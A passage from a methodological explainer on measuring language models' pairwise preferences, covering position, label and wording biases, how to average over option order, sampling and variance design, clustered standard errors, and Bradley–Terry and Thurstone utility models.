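A low bias score can therefore mean two different things. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, yet its fitted word offset was only −0.03, so it was hard to shift. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas, and in the fit, its low score came from two large offsets in opposite directions. Huang also found that s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 with the temperature fixed at 1, so s measures something other than sampling randomness.

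More reasoning reduced some of these effects but not others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning shrank the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02, but the effect of the word remained. Models also don't always reason when asked to. At its low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls.

The analysis assumes that approving and opposing are exact opposites. Someone who neither approves nor opposes could sensibly say "no" to both questions, and the method would count that as bias. This objection applies less to the position effects, since reordering the two answers doesn't change what the question means.

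Other studies also found biases that vary with the model and the form of the question. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a study of several languages, every combination of model and language leaned towards "no" on plain questions. Negative questions reversed the direction in 19 of 48 combinations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". A researcher therefore has to measure yes-or-no bias for each model and type of question, rather than subtract a standard amount.

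### Fifty wordings of one question

Wording is harder to test than order because a question can be rephrased in endless ways. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) started with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model paraphrase it until they had fifty wordings. They tested preferences among first names, numbers and fictional cities. For each kind of item, they showed each model 200 pairs in both orders under all fifty wordings, which took 20,000 comparisons. The five models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B, mostly at a temperature of 1.

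Some preferences held up well on average, such as the preference for larger numbers, which all five models chose between 70% and 79% of the time. But the strength of many preferences, and sometimes their direction, depended on the wording. When asked "Which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that came first in the alphabet. A person might read the question the same way, so it is doubtful that this paraphrase had the same meaning as the original. Other shifts had no obvious cause, such as the unusual results from "Please identify your preferred option among these two names", which seems to mean exactly the same as the original.

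Position effects also varied with the kind of item. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two names 82% of the time, but the first of two numbers only 63%. GPT-5 Mini was close to even on names and numbers, but chose the first city in only 39% of comparisons. A position effect measured on one kind of item may not hold for another, even within the same model.

Blumer and colleagues estimated that differences between wordings accounted for about 1% to 20% of the variance in the results, and differences between pairs for about 3% to 43%. They labelled the rest noise, and it was usually the largest part. But they collected only one answer for each combination of pair, order and wording, so they couldn't distinguish random sampling from a wording that affects one pair and not another. Some of the "noise" may therefore be a repeatable wording effect. Separating the two would require running the same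 prompts again.

Formatting can matter on questions about values too. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models 180 opinion questions at temperature 0. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the full text of the answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human survey. Which country a model seems to resemble most could therefore depend on how the researcher formatted the answers.

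### A design that separates the effects

Researchers can separate these effects by varying each feature independently of the others. For the two jokes, the procedure would be:

1. Write each question with the dentist joke first and again with it second.
2. Assign the labels independently of the order, so that each joke carries "A" in half the prompts for each order.
3. Write several wordings and combine each one with both orders and both label assignments. Four wordings give 16 prompts.
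4. Send each prompt several times, in random sequence and in a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
5. Record the order, labels, wording, model version, temperature and full reply for every sample, including refusals.
6. Estimate the preference, position effect and label effect separately, and compare the results across wordings before pooling them.

Other details irrelevant to the question need the same treatment. In Yin and colleagues' résumé comparisons, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials. The researchers had paired each name with each résumé, so they could tell that the name itself affected the choice.

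The estimates are simplest on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a choice rate p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It is 0 for an even split, positive when the model chooses the option more than half the time, and negative when it chooses it less than half the time. For a one-letter answer at a temperature of 1, it is also the difference between the two tokens' scores. The table gives invented results for one wording of the joke question.

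| Position and label of the dentist joke | Choice rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| First, "A" | 0.88 | 2 |
| First, "B" | 0.73 | 1 |
| Second, "A" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second, "B" | 0.27 | −1 |

The average log-odds is 0.5, which is the estimated preference for the dentist joke. The log-odds average 1.5 when the joke is first and −0.5 when it is second, so the position effect is half the difference, or 1. The average is 1 when the joke is labeled "A" and 0 when it is labeled "B", so the label effect is 0.5. A researcher who always printed "A" first would see only the top and bottom rows. They would estimate the same preference, but they couldn't tell how much of the combined effect of 1.5 came from position and how much from the label.

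### Two ways to average over order

Once a researcher has results from both orders, there are two ways to combine them, and they can give quite different answers. Suppose the preference for the dentist joke is 1 on the log-odds scale and the position effect is 3. Coming first raises the log-odds to 4, and coming second lowers it to −2. The formula for σ gives the choice rates:

σ(1 + 3) = 0.982

σ(1 − 3) = 0.119

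The average of these rates is 0.551, which is how often the model would choose the dentist joke if it came first in half of all prompts. It is the right figure for predicting results in an application that shuffles its options, and it requires no theory of how position affects the choice.

Averaging the log-odds instead gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, which corresponds to a rate of 0.731. This estimates how often the dentist joke would win if position had no effect. The estimate assumes that coming first raises the joke's log-odds by exactly as much as coming second lowers them, and the two rates aren't enough to check this. If the dentist joke gained 4 from coming first while the parrot joke gained only 2, a model with no preference between them would produce the same two rates.

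The position effect might not be additive. Suppose that in 86% of runs the model picks the first joke regardless of content, and in the rest it picks the dentist joke 87% of the time. It would then also pick the dentist joke at rates of about 0.98 when it is listed first and 0.12 when it is listed second. The same data can therefore imply a preference of 0.73 if the researcher assumes an additive effect, or 0.87 if the researcher assumes this one.

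Results from other pairs can help decide between these accounts. If the model ignored content in 86% of runs, it would usually choose even a terrible joke that came first. If position instead adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, a large enough difference in quality would outweigh it. The second account better fits Buchanan and Foster's investment tests, where order never changed the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It also fits Huang's finding that the two forms of a question gave similar results for dilemmas where the model clearly preferred one option.

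*DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that judge other models' answers, applies the additive assumption to many items at once. It gives each judge one score per item and a single order effect, which it adds to the difference between two items' scores. It then removes the order effect to get a corrected preference probability. Using one order effect per judge greatly reduces the number of prompts needed, because every pair helps to estimate it. But Yin and colleagues found that the effect can reverse between good and bad options, in which case a single estimate would overcorrect some pairs and push others further in the wrong direction. A researcher can check for such reversals by estimating the effect separately for different groups of items.

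Averaging log-odds is also difficult with few samples. An option with a true rate of 0.982 wins all ten runs about 83% of the time, which makes its estimated log-odds infinite. Researchers can fit all the pairs together or add a small amount to each count, but the result then depends partly on that choice.

### The dispute over order averaging

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, averages choice rates over both option orders before fitting scores to the options. Critics of the study argue that if order often decides the answer, the underlying preferences must be weak or confounded with habits unrelated to the options. Defenders reply that the study's independent-noise model already allows for variation in each choice, and that order is one more source of it.

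When a model picks "A" in both orders, as it does on some pairs, the critics are right that the position or label effect is stronger than the preference. But the model may still be far from indifferent. In the example above, a model with a preference of 1 would pick its preferred option 73% of the time without the position effect. A model with a strong order effect on close pairs can also have clear preferences elsewhere, as GPT-4o's choices between money and a car showed.

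Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether superficial changes affected the fitted scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the spelling and punctuation, rephrased the question, and replaced "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue". The scores remained highly correlated after each change, which is good evidence against the claim that the whole ranking comes from one wording or set of labels. This result is consistent with the large wording effects that Blumer and colleagues found. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 events ranged from receiving a pet parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness, and differences that large can keep a correlation high even if the wording reverses many close choices.

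The defenders' argument works better for the order of the options than for the distances between them. If the position effect is the same size in both orders, averaging the choice rates never changes which of two options comes out ahead. But it does distort how far ahead that option appears to be:

| True preference (log-odds) | Average rate with a position effect of 3 | Preference implied by that rate |
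|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.551 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 1.86 |

A preference four times as strong as another appears about nine times as strong. The distortion is worse when position effects differ between comparisons. With a preference of 0.5 and no position effect, the model chooses the preferred option 62% of the time, so this preference looks stronger than a preference of 1 with a position effect of 3. Claims about how much more a model values one thing than another are therefore more vulnerable to this distortion than claims about which it values more.

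The researcher knows the option order in every prompt and can use it to predict the answer, so order differs from the noise in an independent-noise model. In a sample of close pairs, GPT-4o consistently leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Treating this lean as variance is reasonable for predicting an average over shuffled prompts, but it discards information about each prompt. A fairer comparison would fit a model with a position term to the unaveraged answers, then check whether it predicts new choices in each order better than the averaged scores do.

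Mazeika and colleagues argued that models answer "A" in both orders to express indifference. That can't always be right, because most of the apparent ties that Yin and colleagues found at temperature 0 concealed a preference. The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because Mazeika and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, where a modest preference can still show up in the average across both orders. A very strong position effect would still hide it. With a preference of 1 and a position effect of 10, the average rate is 0.5001, which no practical number of samples would distinguish from a tie.

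Another way to test for indifference is to offer the model a neutral option. When Khan and colleagues did this, some of *Utility Engineering*'s main findings did not replicate, which supports the idea that a forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. But a model may choose the neutral option for other reasons, such as training to avoid controversial judgements, so that choice doesn't prove indifference.

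Averaging over both orders can give the correct ranking even if the model doesn't choose at the average rate on any single prompt. Randomising the order ensures that neither joke benefits more often from coming first, but each prompt still puts one joke first. In the example with a preference of 1 and a position effect of 3, a user who lists the dentist joke first gets it 98% of the time, and a user who lists it second gets it 12% of the time. Neither user gets it at the average rate of 55%, or at the 73% that the preference alone would produce.

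## How many prompts and samples are enough?

Suppose a researcher sends the joke prompt ten times and gets "A" eight times. The observed rate is 0.8, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, so the model could plausibly pick "A" half the time or nine times in ten.

The Wilson interval contains every probability p that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate p̂, meaning that

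|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of samples, and the square root is the standard error if p were the true probability. For p = 0.5 the standard error is 0.158, so a rate of 0.8 is about 1.9 standard errors away, and 0.5 falls just inside the interval.

A more familiar formula uses p̂ in place of p inside the square root. Here it gives an interval of 0.55 to 1.05, even though a probability can't exceed 1. If all ten answers are "A", the interval has zero width. This happens in 35% of experiments when the true probability is 0.9, so the supposed 95% interval contains 0.9 only about 65% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it about 93% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that intervals based on the normal approximation usually understate the uncertainty badly on small benchmarks.

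If the researcher repeated the experiment many times, collecting ten answers each time, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the choice probability for this prompt. Every repetition would use the same wording, order and settings, so even an interval based on many samples doesn't measure how the choice probability varies with wording. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses two terms from psychological testing for this distinction. Test-retest reliability is consistency between runs of one prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is consistency between equivalent wordings.

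### The error of an average over prompts

To learn about wordings in general, the researcher has to sample wordings too. Suppose they draw K prompt variants at random from a large population and send each one m times. Variant k has choice probability pₖ. Across the population, these probabilities have mean μ and variance τ², called the between-prompt variance.

If we score each "A" as 1 and each "B" as 0, a single answer to variant k has variance pₖ(1 − pₖ). The average of this over the population is the within-prompt variance, σ². The observed rate for one randomly drawn variant then has variance τ² + σ²/m, because the luck of the draw contributes τ² and the average of m answers contributes σ²/m. Averaging over K independent variants divides the total by K:

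variance of the mean = τ²/K + σ²/(Km)

Suppose the mean is 0.7 and the between-prompt standard deviation is 0.2, so τ² is 0.04. The average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) equals μ(1 − μ) − τ², which makes σ² 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17. With 100 calls to the model, the researcher could choose any of these designs:

| Variants | Samples of each | Between-prompt part | Within-prompt part | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent answers |
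|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0400 | 0.0017 | 0.204 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0017 | 0.075 | 37 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.050 | 84 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 0.046 | 100 |

The within-prompt part is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of calls. If every call costs the same, spreading a fixed budget over more variants never makes the estimated mean less precise. A hundred answers to one prompt estimate the mean about as precisely as one answer to each of five separately drawn prompts, and ten thousand answers to that one prompt would still leave the standard error at 0.20.

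### When to repeat a prompt

One sample per variant gives the most precise average, but it doesn't show where the variation comes from. If 100 variants produce 70 "A"s, every variant might have a 0.7 probability of producing "A", or 70 variants might always produce "A" and the other 30 never. A second sample of each variant would distinguish these cases, since the two answers would agree 58% of the time in the first case and always in the second. In general, two answers to the same prompt disagree with probability 2σ², so the researcher can estimate the within-prompt variance σ² by halving the disagreement rate.

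*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that language models grading text agreed better with people when the researchers combined verdicts from several rephrasings of the instructions. But the researchers did not compare this with combining the same number of verdicts from a single prompt, and the paper acknowledges that some of the gain may come from judging repeatedly.

Repeats also make sense when the researcher cares about one particular prompt, such as the one a company uses in its product, or when new variants are expensive to write and check. If a new variant costs as much as c calls, the best number of samples per variant is

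m = √(c × σ²/τ²)

With c = 10 and the variances above, that is six or seven. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between testing more items and repeating each one, in which the best split also depends on both variances.

It takes more repeats to find out which variants favour "A" the most. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, proposes 4σ²/τ² samples per prompt, the point at which real differences make up 80% of the variance in the observed averages. In the example, that is 17. His own data are counts of the brands that chatbots mention, not forced choices. Five runs distinguished 250 different questions with a reliability of 0.96 out of 1, but for five versions of one question about gifts, the reliability was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. He has withdrawn the fixed run counts in his first version, which came from synthetic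 data, and now recommends a pilot study. (His company sells a product that implements the protocol.)

Setting the temperature to 0 is not always a good substitute for repeated sampling, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose the choice probabilities of different prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that τ² is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. At a temperature of 0, σ² falls to 0, but each probability becomes 0 or 1 and τ² rises to 1/4. A single answer to a random prompt still has a variance of 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce it. The mean can also shift. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Reading token probabilities, where the interface allows it, removes the sampling noise without raising τ² or shifting the mean.

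### Which prompts does the result describe?

The standard error of 0.075 for ten variants applies to claims about the whole population of prompts they came from. If the researcher only wants to describe those ten prompts, the between-prompt variance drops out and the standard error from the same hundred answers is 0.041.

In an intermediate case, the population is a list of fifty wordings and the researcher draws ten without repetition. The between-prompt part is then multiplied by 1 − 10/50, which gives a standard error of 0.070. The between-prompt part reaches zero when the study includes all fifty wordings.

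A random draw needs a defined population, but no one has a list of all the ways to ask which joke is funnier. Researchers therefore define the population themselves, often without saying so. Blumer and colleagues had a language model write their fifty wordings, so their population is the paraphrases that model tends to produce. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, tested three openings: "You will be provided with", "Here are" and "Please consider". Its main contrast, between reasoning and conversational models, held under all three, but the openings are so alike that this is little evidence about other wordings. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting methods as a sample from "a broader universe of commonly used strategies". The random-draw formula is doubtful here, since researchers choose such methods deliberately and there are only three.

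The measured between-prompt variance depends on this definition. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), replacing words in the prompt with synonyms changed a model's annotations by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and the annotations from the prompt with restructured clauses differed from those of the other versions by 8 to 28 points. The study measured annotations rather than preferences, but any researcher who allows only synonyms may conclude that wording hardly matters.

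A wider population of prompts may include differences that affect answers much more than paraphrasing does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked models to choose between countries in several contexts, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. In a check on Llama 3.3 70B, with 63,000 answers per set of wordings, paraphrasing changed the model's choices far less than changing the context did. If users ask in all these contexts, a hundred paraphrases of a neutral question could give a narrow interval around an average that applies to few of them.

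The population of prompts can also be too wide. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompt variants as a random draw only if they measure the same thing, with the same task, answer format and amount of reasoning. It treats the model and the temperature as deliberate choices and reports them separately. The most defensible population is a sample of the messages users send if the claim is about chatbot users, or the application's templates if the claim is about one application.

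Researchers don't need to choose option orders at random, because they can use both orders equally often. Results from only one order can be misleading. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how a model's agreement with certain opinions changed with the mix of opinion texts in its training. In most cases, reversing the answer options reversed the direction of the change.

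### Clustered errors

Treating all 100 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.21/100) = 0.046 for every design in the table above. That is correct for 100 variants, but for a single variant it is less than a quarter of the true standard error. Answers to the same prompt form a cluster because they share that prompt's effect on the choice.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one average per variant, then estimate the standard error as the standard deviation of those averages divided by √K, where K is the number of variants. With ten variants, a 95% interval should extend 2.26 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, because ten averages give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With two variants, the multiplier is 12.7.

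Miller introduced the same correction for benchmark questions, which he treats as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he clustered them by passage.

Preference studies often have another kind of clustering because they use the same wordings for many pairs of options. With N pairs, V wordings and m samples of each combination, Messing's formula reduces to

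variance = σ²(pair)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(pair × wording)/(NV) + σ²(sampling)/(NVm)

The pair × wording term covers wordings that affect some pairs differently from others. Adding pairs reduces every term except the wording term. If wordings shift all choices up or down with a standard deviation of 0.1, a study with one wording can't get its standard error below 0.1, even with ten thousand pairs. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they kept narrowing while the errors from the prompt and the judge remained. Wording effects seem to carry over between items. In Blumer and colleagues' study, a wording that favoured the first of two names was likely to also favour the first of two cities.

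### Pairing and the bootstrap

To compare two models, or two settings of one model, researchers should give both the same prompt variants. Taking the difference for each variant then cancels any effect the variant has on both. Suppose each model has the variances from the earlier example and answers each of ten variants ten times, and the two models' choice probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across variants. The standard error of the difference is 0.107 if each model gets its own variants and 0.071 if they share them.

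Pairing has no benefit if the paired results are uncorrelated. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which prompt templates that suited one model often did not suit another. Pairing is therefore probably more useful for comparing two settings of the same model than for comparing two different models.

Repeats become more valuable once pairing has removed much of the variation between questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval, a test with 164 coding questions. Without pairing or repeats, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

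Even so, repeats can't remove the differences between questions. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) calculates how many samples it would take to detect a one-point difference between two methods of drawing tokens. The best estimates were 8 to 32 samples per question on three maths and science benchmarks, and about 210 on AIME 2025, a small set of competition problems. At the upper end of the uncertainty range for AIME, no number of samples would be enough.

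The bootstrap is another way to estimate a standard error. The researcher draws K variants at random from the K in the study, allowing repetition, and keeps all the answers to each variant together. They recalculate the result, repeat this a few thousand times, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average but useful for complicated estimates. A ranking fitted to many choices would be one such estimate. Resampling individual answers instead of whole variants would repeat the clustering mistake. The bootstrap also works poorly with very few variants. With five, its standard error is about 11% smaller than the one from the simple formula, and with one, it cannot detect variation between prompts.

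### Measured variance components

The between-prompt standard deviation of 0.2 in these examples is an assumption, and a study's best design depends on the real value. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this kind of variation, but mostly for tasks other than choosing between options.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models list uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) had fifteen models play 100 different characters and rate 30 moral questions from 0 to 5, ten times each. Messing analysed safety ratings and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

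| Source | Task | Variation between prompts | Variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues | Creative: originality of ideas | 36% of variance | 11% of variance |
| Haase and colleagues | Creative: number of ideas | 4% of variance | 34% of variance |
| Messing | Factual: MMLU accuracy | 2.7% of the average's variance | Little gain from repeats |
| Messing | Safety ratings | Under 0.5% of the average's variance | Under 0.5% of the average's variance |
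| Costa and colleagues | Moral ratings in character | Standard deviation of 0.66 to 1.04 | Standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.30 |
| Blumer and colleagues | Preferences: forced choices | 1% to 20% of variance | Not measured separately |

None of these figures can be assumed to hold in another study. In the bottle task, the same prompts explained about nine times as much of the variance in originality as in the number of ideas, so the numbers of prompts and samples needed can differ even between two measures of the same answers. The 36% also overstates the effect of paraphrasing, because only four of the ten prompts were minor variations on the basic instruction. Five others used a different strategy, such as giving an example or assigning a creative persona.

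Messing divides each variance component by the number of items, prompts or repeats and reports its share of the variance in the final average, so his percentages aren't comparable with those of Haase and colleagues. In his MMLU results, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants, perhaps because wording matters less when a question has a correct answer that the model knows. In the safety ratings, wording had almost no effect on average, but the combination of wording and judge model contributed 12.4% of the variance, so a wording that made one judge stricter could make another more lenient.

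The moral ratings are closer to preferences. But playing a character should change a model's answers in a way that paraphrasing the prompt should not, and Costa and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which suppresses variation between repeats. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) shows that variation better. It asked 19 model configurations moral questions about healthcare, repeating each question ten times. Depending on the question, the typical model gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs, so a single run would often have returned a less common answer.

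Blumer and colleagues come closest to providing the figures needed to plan a study of forced choices between preferences. But they have no repeated answers, so they have no separate estimate of sampling noise. A researcher would need to run a pilot to get one.

### Experiments with fixed budgets

PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates a model's performance under many prompt templates without testing every template on every question. In its simplest form, it assumes that

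P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function from the previous section, θᵢ measures how well template i works, and βⱼ measures how hard question j is. Each answer provides information about both its template and its question. A balanced sampling rule tests every template and every question about the same number of times. On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the spread of scores across 100 templates with as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full.

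This gives percentiles as well as an average. The 5th percentile, for example, indicates how well the model works for users who write poor prompts. A preference study could use the same approach to estimate how often the dentist joke wins under the least favourable wordings. But the 100 templates are a fixed list, and the simplest form of the method assumes that each template either helps on every question or hurts on every question. A wording that favours the dentist joke over one rival but not another would violate that assumption.

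Later studies examined how best to divide a fixed number of calls. Messing compared three designs on MMLU. One followed a plan based on a pilot, which added new questions first and new wordings only when the questions ran out. Using one wording and repeating each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan. Using one wording with no repeats stopped reducing error once the questions ran out, and at larger budgets it had about twice the plan's error.

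Repeating some prompts can still be worthwhile. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 answers per model configuration between new coding tasks and repeats of the same tasks. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Repeats help when their answers rarely differ, because that justifies a tighter limit on the error.

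If the goal is a separate estimate for each prompt, equal numbers of samples are wasteful. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, send more queries for the items on which a judge model's scores vary most, which lowers the largest error for the same budget. In a forced choice, a prompt with a probability of 0.5 needs about five times as many samples as one with a probability of 0.95 to reach the same standard error. (Choosing which pairs of options to compare for a ranking is a different problem.)

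In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew between 4 and 128 questions from TruthfulQA, a factual test, and measured how much models' responses changed when the questions were reworded. Five of their six measures of variability levelled off by 16 questions. The 16 are different questions, not wordings of one question, and they ran the models at a temperature of 0. Sixteen questions may also be too few for a precise average, because the standard error of an average keeps shrinking as questions are added, even after the standard deviation has levelled off.

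### Planning a study

With a fixed budget, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. State whether the result will describe one prompt, a fixed list or a population, and write down the rule for drawing from the population.
2. Run a pilot with ten wordings, sending each one five times in each option order. This takes 100 calls.
3. Estimate σ² as half the rate at which two answers to an identical prompt disagree. Then calculate one average per wording, and estimate τ² as the variance of those averages minus σ²/10. If identical prompts disagree 34% of the time and the averages have a standard deviation of 0.24, σ² is 0.17 and τ² is about 0.04.
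4. Choose a target standard error s and calculate the number of wordings, K = (τ² + σ²/m)/s². For a standard error of 0.05 with one sample in each order, the answer is 50 wordings and 100 calls. With ten samples per wording, it is 23 wordings and 230 calls. Allow some margin, because a standard deviation estimated from ten wordings can easily be off by a quarter.
5. Spend the main budget on new wordings, and add repeats only when suitable wordings run out or the result has to describe individual prompts. When comparing models, give them all the same wordings.
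6. Calculate the standard error from one average per wording, or bootstrap whole wordings. Report it with the number of wordings and samples, both variances and the rule from step 1.

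## How are pairwise choices turned into a utility scale?

A well-planned study can estimate how often a model picks the dentist joke over the parrot joke. But fifty jokes form 1,225 pairs, and measuring the choice rate for every pair takes many prompts and produces a list that is hard to take in. Researchers therefore fit a utility scale, which gives each joke one score and predicts the choice rate for any pair from its two scores. The scale summarises the measured rates and predicts the untested ones, and both uses rely on assumptions about how choice rates depend on scores.

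### The Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model, each option i has a score θᵢ, and the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Here σ is the logistic function, so the difference between two scores is the log-odds of the choice. A difference of 0 gives a rate of 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Elo ratings used in chess are based on this model.

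The formula is a softmax over two options, and each joke must keep the same score in every comparison. The log-odds of choosing the dentist joke over a third joke must therefore equal the log-odds of choosing the dentist joke over the parrot joke plus the log-odds of choosing the parrot joke over the third joke.

### Fitting three jokes by hand

Suppose the third joke is about a ghost, and a researcher collects 30 answers per pair, half in each order. The table shows two possible sets of results.

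| Pair | Wins in study 1 | Log-odds in study 1 | Wins in study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist over parrot | 20 of 30 | 0.69 | 20 of 30 |
| Parrot over ghost | 20 of 30 | 0.69 | 20 of 30 |
| Dentist over ghost | 24 of 30 | 1.39 | 18 of 30 |

In study 1, the first two log-odds add up to the third (apart from rounding). Scores of 0.69 for the dentist joke, 0 for the parrot joke and −0.69 for the ghost joke reproduce all three rates exactly.

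No scores can do that in study 2, because the first two rates imply 24 wins for the dentist joke over the ghost joke and it won only 18. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed answers most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, these scores maximise

Σ wᵢⱼ log σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

At the maximum, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The dentist joke won 38 times in total, the parrot joke 30 and the ghost joke 22. These totals are symmetric around the parrot joke, so the scores have the form a, 0 and −a, and the dentist joke's wins give

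30σ(a) + 30σ(2a) = 38

Trying a few values gives a = 0.37. The fitted rates are 0.59, 0.59 and 0.68, while the observed rates are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.60. A misfit at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so study 2 is only weak evidence against the model. The three scores alone do not reveal the misfit.

### The Thurstone model

In Thurstone's model, an option's appeal varies from one choice to the next. It follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the option with more appeal at that moment wins. If the two appeals are independent, their variances add, so

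P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s²(x) + s²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The simplest version gives every option the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 1, the two-in-three win rates from study 1 put neighbouring jokes 0.61 apart. The model then predicts that the dentist joke beats the ghost joke about 80.5% of the time, while Bradley–Terry predicts 80%. Telling these predictions apart would take roughly 20,000 answers.

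The two models differ more at the extremes. If x beats y 95% of the time and y beats z 95% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that z beats x in 0.28% of choices, and Thurstone predicts 0.05%. Ameli and colleagues say that researchers usually prefer Bradley–Terry's logistic curve because it is easier to compute and allows more of these upsets, which fits real data better.

Other versions give each option its own standard deviation. Suppose the parrot joke has a mean of 0, the dentist joke 1 and the ghost joke 2, and that the ghost joke has a standard deviation of 3 while the other two have 1. The ghost joke beats the dentist joke 62% of the time and the parrot joke 74% of the time. But the dentist joke beats the parrot joke 76% of the time, more often than the ghost joke does, even though the ghost joke has the higher mean. This can't happen when all the standard deviations are equal. These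 versions have twice as many quantities to estimate, and the same difference between two means can give different choice rates.

Both formulas assume independent noise in each option's utility. If a language model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, neither formula is guaranteed to fit them. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that an average of several Thurstone models is not always a Thurstone model.

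### Which features of the scores are arbitrary?

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predicted rates, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Researchers therefore set the zero point by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes the scores sum to zero. A negative score then shows only that an option is below the set's average, not that the model dislikes it. A score of 2 also doesn't mean that an option is twice as good as one with a score of 1.

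The unit is arbitrary too. In the Thurstone model, doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes no prediction. Bradley–Terry scores are in log-odds, but how strong a preference one unit represents depends on how noisy the choices are, and therefore on the temperature. If two jokes are 2 apart for one language model and 1 apart for another, the first may have a stronger preference or may just answer less randomly. Comparing differences within a single language model avoids this problem, as long as the formula is right.

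Mazeika and colleagues mention another obstacle to comparing models. Their prompts don't specify the current state of the world, so different models' answers may be based on different assumptions about it. For example, news of a cure for cancer might have a low utility for a model whose answers assume that cancer has already been cured.

### When the model never changes its answer

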